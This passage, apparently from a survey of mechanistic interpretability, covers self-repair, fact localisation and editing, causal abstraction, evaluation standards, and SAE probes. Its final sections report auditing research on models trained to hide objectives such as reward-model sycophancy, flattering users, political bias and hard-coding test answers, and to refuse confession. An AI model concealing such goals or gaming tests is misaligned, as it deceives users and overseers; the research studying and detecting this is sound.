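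In another mechanism, later components cancel part of what earlier ones add. If an early head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although the head's direct effect was 1.0. Attention heads can also do this cancelling. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the gift sentences to two heads that normally lower the logit of the name the model has copied.

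It is therefore unclear whether the direct effect or the total effect better measures a component's importance. The direct effect describes the component's contribution in the intact model, and the total effect describes how much the model depends on it. Self-repair can make the two very different. A researcher who wants to know how the model normally works might wrongly dismiss a component with a small total effect. Someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability might ablate the component with the largest direct effect and find that the model still has the ability.

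Researchers can still find circuits despite self-repair. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires deciding which components belong in it, and that a few components matter far more than the rest. Those usually stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Components near the cut-off for inclusion are more likely to be misclassified.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to change it

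*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether researchers who know where a model stores a fact should edit the model there. The test used 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added random noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so the model no longer gave the right answer. Then they restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Layers that restored a large share appeared to hold the fact. To edit the fact, they used ROME, which alters the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the greatest possible rise.

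The tracing results did not show where editing would work. At layer 6, ROME's default editing layer for this model, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

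ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to predict. But this also means that a successful edit doesn't prove that a fact is stored at the edited layer, because the same edit would have succeeded at almost any other. Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other editing methods, models and datasets.

They also tried editing tasks closer to what causal tracing measures. In one, they edited the model to produce the right answer despite a noisy subject. The tracing results were then related to edit success, but the researchers still got better results by ignoring them and always editing an early or middle layer.

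Tracing and editing can point to different layers without either being faulty. Tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the model on a given prompt. An edit only has to add a signal strong enough to override that information, and it can often do this from a different layer because every layer writes to the same residual stream.

Later work has confirmed the warning but also qualified it. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that supports Hase and colleagues on further models. But *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that the link between tracing and editing differed between two models that write by filling in masked tokens. The correlation between the strength of a layer's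 tracing effect and how well edits to that layer worked was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. These figures compare whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues also compared individual facts, so tracing may sometimes identify a good general region for editing without showing which layer to edit for a particular fact.

### One token at a time

Most circuits explain a single choice between tokens. The gift sentences came from 15 templates, and every name in them was a single token. In the addition task that Rai, Geva and Yao used, both the numbers and their sum had to be single tokens. The scores are narrower still, because the logit difference compares only the two names. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%, so about half of the probability went to other tokens, most of which the logit difference leaves out.

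People who worry about AI systems usually worry about behaviour that spans many tokens, such as a misleading argument or a series of commands that damages a computer. If an explanation correctly predicts 99% of a model's tokens and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it predicts every token of a 500-token answer is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Many of the mistakes would be harmless, such as predicting a synonym, but adding or omitting a single "not" could reverse the answer's meaning.

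When a model uses tools, its input also includes search results, files and error messages that nobody wrote for an experiment. A decision to delete a file could depend on a line the model read thousands of tokens earlier and on several conclusions it has drawn since. A circuit for the token "delete" would explain the last step, but a full explanation would also have to connect that step to the earlier ones, some of which depend on how the outside software responded.

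Models that write out their reasoning make part of this easier by showing some intermediate results as text. But the text may not match the computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers by carrying the one, but its attribution graph showed a different method. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They warn that as models grow, they may develop reasoning that researchers "cannot yet trace".

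Mixture-of-experts models, such as the one in Goodfire's study of neurons, add a further difficulty because they use different parts of the network for different tokens. If a layer has 64 small MLPs, called experts, and its router selects 4 for each token, that layer alone has 635,376 possible combinations. A circuit found on one set of prompts can include only the experts those prompts used, and if a prompt is worded differently, the router may select experts that nobody has examined.

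Routing also complicates ablation and patching. A small change to an early activation can make a later router choose different experts, so the intervention can change which experts process a token as well as the inputs they receive. Researchers could hold the router's choices fixed, but they would then be studying a model that cannot reroute tokens as the real one does.

### What partial explanations can do

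Defenders of circuit research can reply that an incomplete account may still predict something new. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the recipient by ruling out the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. They added a sentence that mentioned Mary again before John gave her the milk. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors.

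This is evidence for the circuit, but it supports only part of the account. The proposed rule eliminates both names when both are repeated, yet the model still preferred "Mary" on more than three-quarters of the prompts. Wang and colleagues admit that they do not fully understand these cases, and that someone could have found such prompts without knowing about the circuit. OpenAI's prediction that its sparse models would misread long nested lists is more impressive, because it followed from a specific account of how the circuit counts brackets.

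Being able to control a model's behaviour is also useful, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than being able to predict it. An edit can change which fact a model recalls even when it targets a different part of the model from the one where causal tracing locates that fact.

The other reply is that every science explains things at several levels. A biologist can explain how the heart pumps blood without following each molecule. Jonas and Kording agree that understanding a system involves more than one level. They borrow a division from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the way its physical parts carry out that procedure. The standard account of the microprocessor describes larger units such as adders and memory registers and barely mentions individual transistors, but engineers can also explain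 how transistors form logic gates and how gates form an adder.

Language models lack most of those connecting levels. Researchers can describe many neurons and many behaviours, but they can explain how the neurons produce the behaviour in only a few narrow cases. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, start from a philosophical definition of a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. They judge that most research in the field completes only fragments of the task of explaining a whole network, such as locating a feature or finding a circuit.

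A higher-level account could also remain true when the components differ. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks what justifies applying a finding about one model to another. Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of the open Pythia model, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied more. The claim that models of this kind develop a previous-token head early in training is therefore more likely to apply to other models than the claim that the second head in layer 3 attends to the previous token.

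The study measured only where the heads attended, not what the models used the information for, and a previous-token head is one of the simplest components known. But the study illustrates how a claim about function can hold across models when a claim about a particular component does not. Researchers would need many more such claims, including some about how functions combine, to predict a model's behaviour without running it.

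## How can anyone tell that an explanation is the right one?

Several accounts of what a network's components compute may fit the same ablation and patching results. Researchers can test an account with a method called causal abstraction. They write a simple algorithm, match each of its intermediate values to some part of the network, and swap corresponding values in both. If the algorithm describes the network correctly, both should give the same output after every swap.

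### Swapping values in an algorithm and a network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that makes these swaps easy to follow. A network receives four items, x₁ to x₄, and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm for the task has two steps:

v₁ = whether x₁ and x₂ match; v₂ = whether x₃ and x₄ match

answer = "yes" if v₁ and v₂ are equal, otherwise "no"

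Suppose the input is P P Q R. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". On another input, S T U U, the first pair doesn't match. If we copy v₁ from this run into the run on P P Q R, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". Researchers test the network the same way. They run it on S T U U, save the activations they think hold v₁, and paste them into the run on P P Q R. The trial succeeds if the network now answers "yes".

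One trial proves little, because other algorithms may predict the same result. Suppose the network doesn't compute v₁ at all, but carries x₁ forward and makes every comparison at the end. Swapping x₁ would then turn P P Q R into S P Q R, in which neither pair matches, so the answer would again be "yes". A different second input separates the two algorithms:

| Second input | Answer on P P Q R after swapping v₁ | Answer on P P Q R after swapping x₁ |
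|---|---|---|
| S T U U | Yes | Yes |
| S S U V | No | Yes |

Researchers repeat such swaps on many pairs of inputs and report how often the network gives the algorithm's answer, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. When there are only two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%.

The value v₁ may be spread over many neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which rotates the activation space, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as closely as possible. The researchers then measure accuracy on inputs not used in training.

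### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every possible circuit.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. Two of them are

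(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate values can differ. If a and b are both 1, both brackets equal 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second. A network that computed XOR with one formula would therefore have different internal values from a network that used the other.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. They found 159 mappings from an algorithm to neurons that passed every swap, including some for each algorithm.

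A single neuron can have more than one interpretation because researchers choose which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and its activation is their sum, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. If every activation above 0.5 counts as 1, the neuron computes "a OR b". If the threshold is 1.5, it computes "a AND b". Both descriptions are accurate, but it is more exact to say that the neuron adds its inputs. Some of the rival explanations may therefore result from describing everything as logic gates.

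As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the options to a single explanation.

These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. A richer task might eliminate more candidates. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained one network on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. But they also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can make a similar count for a language model, so we don't know how many explanations would fit such a model equally well.

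### When the mapping does the work

DAS allows only rotations, which limits how much the mapping itself can compute. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any limit the test becomes empty. Under certain assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. They assume that

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- every layer retains enough information to identify the input exactly;
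- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's values.

If the activations identify the input, an unrestricted mapping can recover the input from them, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and select activations that make the network produce that answer. The network then passes every trial only because the mapping has solved the task.

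Sutter and colleagues also showed that this can happen in practice. They replaced the rotation with a small reversible neural network and tried to match the two-step algorithm to an untrained network with random weights. The match held for more than 80% of the swaps. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the gift sentences, using an algorithm that checks the order in which the two names appear. The algorithm matched untrained models of every size perfectly, although an untrained model cannot do the task.

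The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. The mapping's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names it had not been trained on. Accuracy also stayed near 50% for the algorithm that carries x₁ forward, with every kind of mapping, possibly because the mapping networks were too small. Testing on unfamiliar inputs and on untrained networks can therefore expose many false matches.

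Researchers could also allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. As the largest Pythia model learned the gift task, the linear mapping's accuracy followed the model's own performance much more closely than the complex mapping's did. But even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Linear mappings also miss any information that the model encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex a mapping should be, and recommend deciding case by case.

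### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can mislead even if the mapping is linear, because the patch can activate a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model does not normally use.

A network with three hidden values is enough to show the effect. For an input x, let

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

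The value h₁ contains x, but the output does not depend on it. The output does depend on h₂, but h₂ is always 0. Only h₃ does any work. Now patch the direction (1, 1, 0) from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = −1:

| | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run, x = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Other run, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Original run after the patch | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The output changes exactly as if x had changed from −1 to 1, even though h₃ has not changed. The patch moved part of the difference in h₁, which has no effect, into h₂, which is normally inactive. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores x along this direction and uses it. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would have revealed the mistake, because neither patch would have changed the output.

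Makelov and colleagues asked for additional evidence that a patched subspace is the one the model uses, but they did not conclude that researchers should stop patching subspaces.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues answered Makelov and colleagues in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply was that explanations found with DAS are useful because they still let researchers predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once each side states what it wants from an explanation.

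That is true if the goal is only to change the output, which the patch does reliably, but the patch doesn't show how the network normally produces its answer. Disabling h₁ and h₂ would not stop this network from using x, and it would work just as before.

### Three explanations of the same kind of network

Even thorough work on toy networks can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 113. Researchers had an explanation for the network that learned this operation, and they wanted to know whether a similar one held for other groups.

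In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation based on representation theory, which represents each element of a group as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices has the same effect as combining the elements. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this was incomplete and offered an alternative based on cosets, equal-sized classes that divide up a group. In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues showed that both accounts were incomplete and proposed a broader one that includes them.

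Adding 5 and 2 in clock arithmetic with six numbers, 0 to 5, shows how different the two earlier ideas are. The matrix method represents each number n as a rotation of n × 60 degrees. The rotations for 5 and 2 add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, so the answer is 1. The coset method first splits the numbers into odd and even. Since 5 is odd and 2 is even, the answer must be 1, 3 or 5. The method then splits the numbers into {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Both 5 and 2 belong to {2, 5}, and the sum of any two members of that set is in {1, 4}. The answer is therefore 1, the only number in both {1, 3, 5} and {1, 4}.

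The earlier work still has value after these revisions, because the latest account includes its findings. But the revisions were needed even for small networks with a precisely defined task, where researchers could examine every weight. Explanations of parts of large language models deserve less confidence, particularly since other teams have rarely tried to replace them with better ones.

### How hard is it to find a circuit?

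Researchers cannot identify the right explanation by checking every candidate, because the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets. But a large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. A computer can sort forty names instantly, even though they have about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders.

In 2024 Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, meaning that no method can solve every case in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Méloux and colleagues take results like this as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits.

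The proofs concern the hardest cases, and trained networks may be easier. Researchers can also find useful circuits with methods that offer no guarantees, as they did for the gift sentences. Adolfi and colleagues showed that some less ambitious questions about circuits are tractable. Measuring a proposed circuit's score on a set of prompts only requires running the model.

Having several possible explanations is a separate problem from the difficulty of finding one. Méloux and colleagues could find every circuit in their small network but had no way of choosing among them.

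### Tests with a known answer

Compiled programs and planted triggers let researchers check a tool against a known answer. Barez and colleagues recommend more benchmarks like these, built on artificial tasks with known circuits. A tool that fails on a compiled network is unlikely to do better on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail there, because compiled networks are usually tidier than trained ones.

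Aaron Mueller and colleagues created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (2025), which compares methods on the same tasks in trained language models. One part scores how well a method locates the components and connections that a model needs for a task. Attribution methods, which estimate the effects of all connections at once instead of patching each separately, were among the best at this.

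The other part starts with a variable that an algorithm for the task would use and scores how well a method locates it in the model's activations. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

This comparison favours DAS, because researchers train it to find the variable in question, whereas they train an SAE without specifying a variable. SAEs may still help people notice variables they had not thought of. But if SAE features were the units a model computes with, one would expect them to match known variables better than neurons do. The result also depends on whether the model uses the variables the benchmark's designers chose.

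### Five things to measure

Barez and colleagues argue that no single score is enough and propose five dimensions for judging an explanation.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match what happens when researchers intervene? | Correlation between the scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified components account for? | Share of prompts on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
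| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should not matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings or paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance without them, and with only them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of what the model will do |

Causal validity combines three measures. Suppose a model scores 3.0 on a task, 0.6 when researchers ablate a circuit, and 2.7 when they ablate everything else. Then

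necessity = 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8

sufficiency = 2.7/3.0 = 0.9

Specificity compares the circuit's effect on this task with its effects on others. Ablating the circuit lowers the score on this task by 2.4 points. If ablation also lowers scores on a set of control tasks by a total of 1.6 points, specificity is 2.4/(2.4 + 1.6) = 0.6. The circuit matters a great deal to this task, but 40% of its measured effect is on the control tasks.

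These three numbers don't depend on what anyone thinks the circuit computes, so two different interpretations of the same circuit get the same scores. To choose between them, researchers need swaps for which the interpretations predict different outputs. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) makes a similar point about attention heads. A head may be necessary for a behaviour, carry readable information, and restore the behaviour when researchers undo its ablation, but they should not claim to know its role until they have tested that role with matched interventions.

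Stability may be the hardest standard to meet. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), evidence from circuit analysis often changed when the analyst made different but defensible choices, with an overall "flip rate" of 0.73. The choice of metric had the most influence, but standardising it lowered the rate by only 0.14. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the whole field agreed on how to score circuits.

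Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other formulas might suit some cases better and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. Measuring all five dimensions would also be expensive, especially since the last requires studies with people.

### Calls for scientific standards

Three position papers in 2026 argued for higher standards in the field, though not all for the same ones. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) argues that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism across runs and on unfamiliar inputs, and predictive if they can use it to predict how the model will behave in a new situation.

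Their main example is a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish and chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose a neuron promotes the masculine form, and that in the training text all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. Sentences like those in the training text can't show whether the neuron detects doctors or men, but a sentence about a male nurse can. If the neuron is inactive on that sentence, it probably detects doctors, and the model is inferring gender from profession. If it is active, it may detect men.

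Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods on whether they are reproducible, falsifiable and predictive, and conclude that none meets all three standards. They judge probes to be reproducible and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) not to be, and rate both as only possibly falsifiable and predictive. These ratings are brief judgements rather than measurements, but the reproducibility rating for SAEs fits the evidence that their features vary with the random seed.

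Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should explain why training produces a mechanism, not only how the finished model works. They note that most circuit studies examine one model, often at a single point in its training, so nobody knows whether the circuit would appear in another model. They think a good theory would predict a model's properties before training ends, and ideally before it begins. They compare this to Charles Darwin's prediction that an orchid with a nectar tube almost 30 centimetres long must be pollinated by a moth with a tongue to match, which naturalists found decades later. They add that prediction is necessary but not sufficient, since a curve fitted to earlier training runs can predict the next one without explaining anything.

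*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging research by the decisions it makes possible outside interpretability. It treats this partly as a test of truth, because a finding that works in practice is less likely to be an artefact of the analysis. This argument is only partly convincing, because the patch in the three-value network also works, yet it gives a false picture of how the network computes its output.

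Fazl Barez co-authored all three papers, so they are not independent assessments of the field. Some separate evidence suggests that researchers overstate their results. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) used language models to compare the strength of 186 claims with the strength of the methods behind them. Depending on the model, between 34% and 51% of the claims went further than the method allowed. The raters agreed only moderately, so the exact share is uncertain. The paper's checklist of common mistakes includes claiming to have found "the" circuit without testing alternatives.

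Some proposals would make such mistakes easier to catch. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) suggests that researchers state every claim in a common format that lists the components, connections, interventions and measured results, so that software can recompute the scores. Claims that hadn't been through the agreed tests would be labelled "largely uncertain". *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how psychologists, after many of their published results failed to replicate, began to register their analysis plans in advance, use larger samples, and correct for the number of hypotheses they had tested. The analysis plan for *Explanation Multiplicity* was likewise published before the main experiment.

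### Should anyone expect a single correct explanation?

Explanations do not conflict if they describe a network at different levels or answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues therefore counted explanations as incompatible only if they had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way, but differed in the algorithm they described or where they located it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a form of scientific realism, because researchers hope to discover the one true algorithm. The alternative is pragmatism, under which an explanation only has to serve its purpose. Méloux and colleagues point to a similar situation in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results.

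The comparison works only for explanations that always make the same predictions. Suppose one researcher thinks that a model refuses requests because it represents them as harmful, and another thinks it responds to words that are common in harmful requests. Both explanations might fit every prompt in a test set, but they would predict different responses to a dangerous request phrased in innocent language. Anyone responsible for the model's safety would need to know which explanation was right.

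When more than one explanation fits the evidence, interpretability researchers can in principle decide between them more easily than most scientists could, because they can run a model on any input and change any activation. But they first have to think of an input for which the explanations predict different results. Barez and colleagues advise treating a mechanistic finding as the best explanation that current evidence supports, not the only possible one.

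## Do these tools beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Engineers who have to block dangerous requests or find out why a model misbehaves can use a rough tool if it works better or takes fewer resources than the alternatives, even if it doesn't give the one correct explanation of a network. Researchers have often left these alternatives, called baselines, out of their evaluations. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* argues that most studies had judged SAEs by proxy measures such as reconstruction error, and that few had compared them rigorously with standard methods.

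Suppose an SAE feature is active on 90 of every 100 requests for malware. If an ordinary probe trained on the same activations catches 97, or asking the model whether each request is harmful catches 95, then the feature works but adds nothing. A probe also reads activations, so if it does better, that counts against SAEs but not against looking inside the model, whereas a better result from prompting counts against both.

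### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test they had hoped SAEs would pass. They wanted a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful intent in user requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model. Some of the harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text meant to stop the model from refusing.

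The team trained its detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks absent from the training prompts. To make the task harder, the team also placed harmful text inside harmless requests. For example, a training prompt might ask how many words a dangerous instruction contains, while a test prompt might ask the model to repeat the instruction in capitals.

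A linear probe can use every entry of the activation vector, while an SAE probe uses the strengths of one or a few features. Smith and colleagues expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar prompts. They expected the SAE probe to do better on unfamiliar ones, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs has less opportunity to learn coincidences in the training data. They scored both by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

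The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training set. Probes using about 20 features fitted it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations scored only 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. Testing only on familiar prompts can therefore make an SAE look nearly lossless.

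Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAE probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly. The SAEs may also represent spurious correlations as cleanly as they represent harm, in which case limiting a probe to a few features would not stop it from relying on those correlations. In hindsight, the team was unsure that even a perfect SAE should beat simpler methods on this task. Results from one task on one model were not conclusive, but together with similar results elsewhere they persuaded the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

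The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones responded to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this clue from the data, which also helped the linear probe, since it would presumably have learned the same shortcut. The final scores therefore understate what the SAEs contributed.

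### Scarce data and bad labels

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), who included two members of the DeepMind team, looked for conditions that might suit SAEs better. Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with other classifiers on a wide variety of datasets, including cases with few examples or many wrong labels. SAE probes occasionally did better. According to Smith and colleagues, this happened mainly where the labels were badly corrupted, and perhaps where data were scarce.

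Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding SAE probes improves an ensemble of classifiers, since even a weaker classifier can help if it makes different mistakes from the others. They could not design an ensemble with SAE probes that consistently beat the ensembles without them. This suggests that SAE probes carry little information that ordinary probes lack.

The same study weakens the case for using SAEs to clean data. One SAE feature predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as well as a well-known dataset's own labels did, which exposed how unreliable those labels were. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simple methods, such as reading the texts that most activate a linear probe. DeepMind's researchers thought reading those texts would probably have revealed their question marks too.

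Some earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels, the study's lead authors, mention one in which, when labelled data were scarce, removing SAE features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. They note that each positive study examined a single example in detail, and that the baselines varied in rigour. Anthropic researchers had also found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse when they used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. But that method does not systematically beat a probe that uses attention to pick out the relevant tokens.

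### Steering against prompting

In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark that compares methods for steering Gemma 2 models and detecting concepts in them. Prompting, the natural baseline for steering, worked better than any other method, and fine-tuning came second. For detecting a concept, it was hard to beat the difference between the average activation on texts that contain it and the average on texts that don't. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

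Later methods narrowed the gap. Wu and colleagues trained steering vectors on pairs of better and worse responses, and these vectors performed much closer to prompting. Dana Arad and colleagues used ordinary SAEs but chose features by their effect on the model's output, and found that steering with those features could compete with methods trained on labelled examples.

Choosing features well is hard even for capable AI agents. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), the best agents scored 92.91 at finding features that are active on the right text, close to an expert reference's 98.92. When researchers used the chosen features to steer a model, the agents scored 31.47 and the reference scored 57.75. A feature that is active whenever a topic comes up may do little to make the model write about that topic.

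### Auditing models with planted secrets

Detection and steering both begin with a known target. In an audit, investigators do not know what they are looking for, so an unsupervised tool such as an SAE should be most likely to beat simpler methods there. Researchers test this on models with a planted secret, much as Casper and colleagues did with their image triggers.

The best-known example is an experiment that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported in March 2025. They first trained a model on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, the study found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was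 doing so. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, whether or not this served the user.

The three teams that found the objective had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team, which failed, could only chat with the model. This result shows that access matters, but not which kind. A team with the training data could search it for suspicious documents and might find the invented study without looking at any activations.

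A follow-up that replaced the human teams with AI agents suggests that the data mattered a great deal. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own data but failed with one whose training data did not include the invented documents. The first SAE may have served mostly as an indirect way to search the data.

Testing tools on one model with one secret gives little evidence for ranking them, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and then trained it not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

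Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% of 896 runs. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to keep its secret. This did not require examining the model's internals. The next two best tools worked similarly. One had the model write the user's next message (53.2%), and the other forced it to begin its reply with chosen words (51.6%).

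The internal tools did worse, and their value depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. On models trained with documents describing the secret behaviour and given the milder training against confession, the five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models trained with example conversations, they made almost no difference. Where the training against confession was stronger, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on average. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering a model towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models produced false confessions that misled the agent.

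Internal tools could still supply a useful hint. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 with an SAE, whose features for AI governance suggested what to ask. Two of the prompting tools led to 15 successes. Another model secretly cheated on impossible coding problems by writing in the answers to the tests. An SAE feature for the input and output formats of programming contests almost directly revealed this, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it.

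The comparison somewhat favored the winning tools. They used a second model to write new prompts, and the agent could guide them with hints, while the SAE and two other internal tools used the same 50 generic prompts in every audit. Without the second model, the prompting tools did no better than conversation, so much of their advantage came from automation. An internal tool with the same help might have scored higher. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect the gap between useful evidence and successful audits to shrink as agents improve.

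The outcome also depends on how readily the models state their planted biases. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), auditors without internal tools succeeded more often on models that did so readily, with a correlation of 0.79. A benchmark full of such models will favour methods that read outputs. But even on the most secretive type of model in *AuditBench*, no tool, internal or output-based, beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

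Barez and colleagues cite a similar 2026 finding by Adam Karvonen and colleagues that current tools for examining model internals did not clearly help auditing agents.

### Turning activations into text

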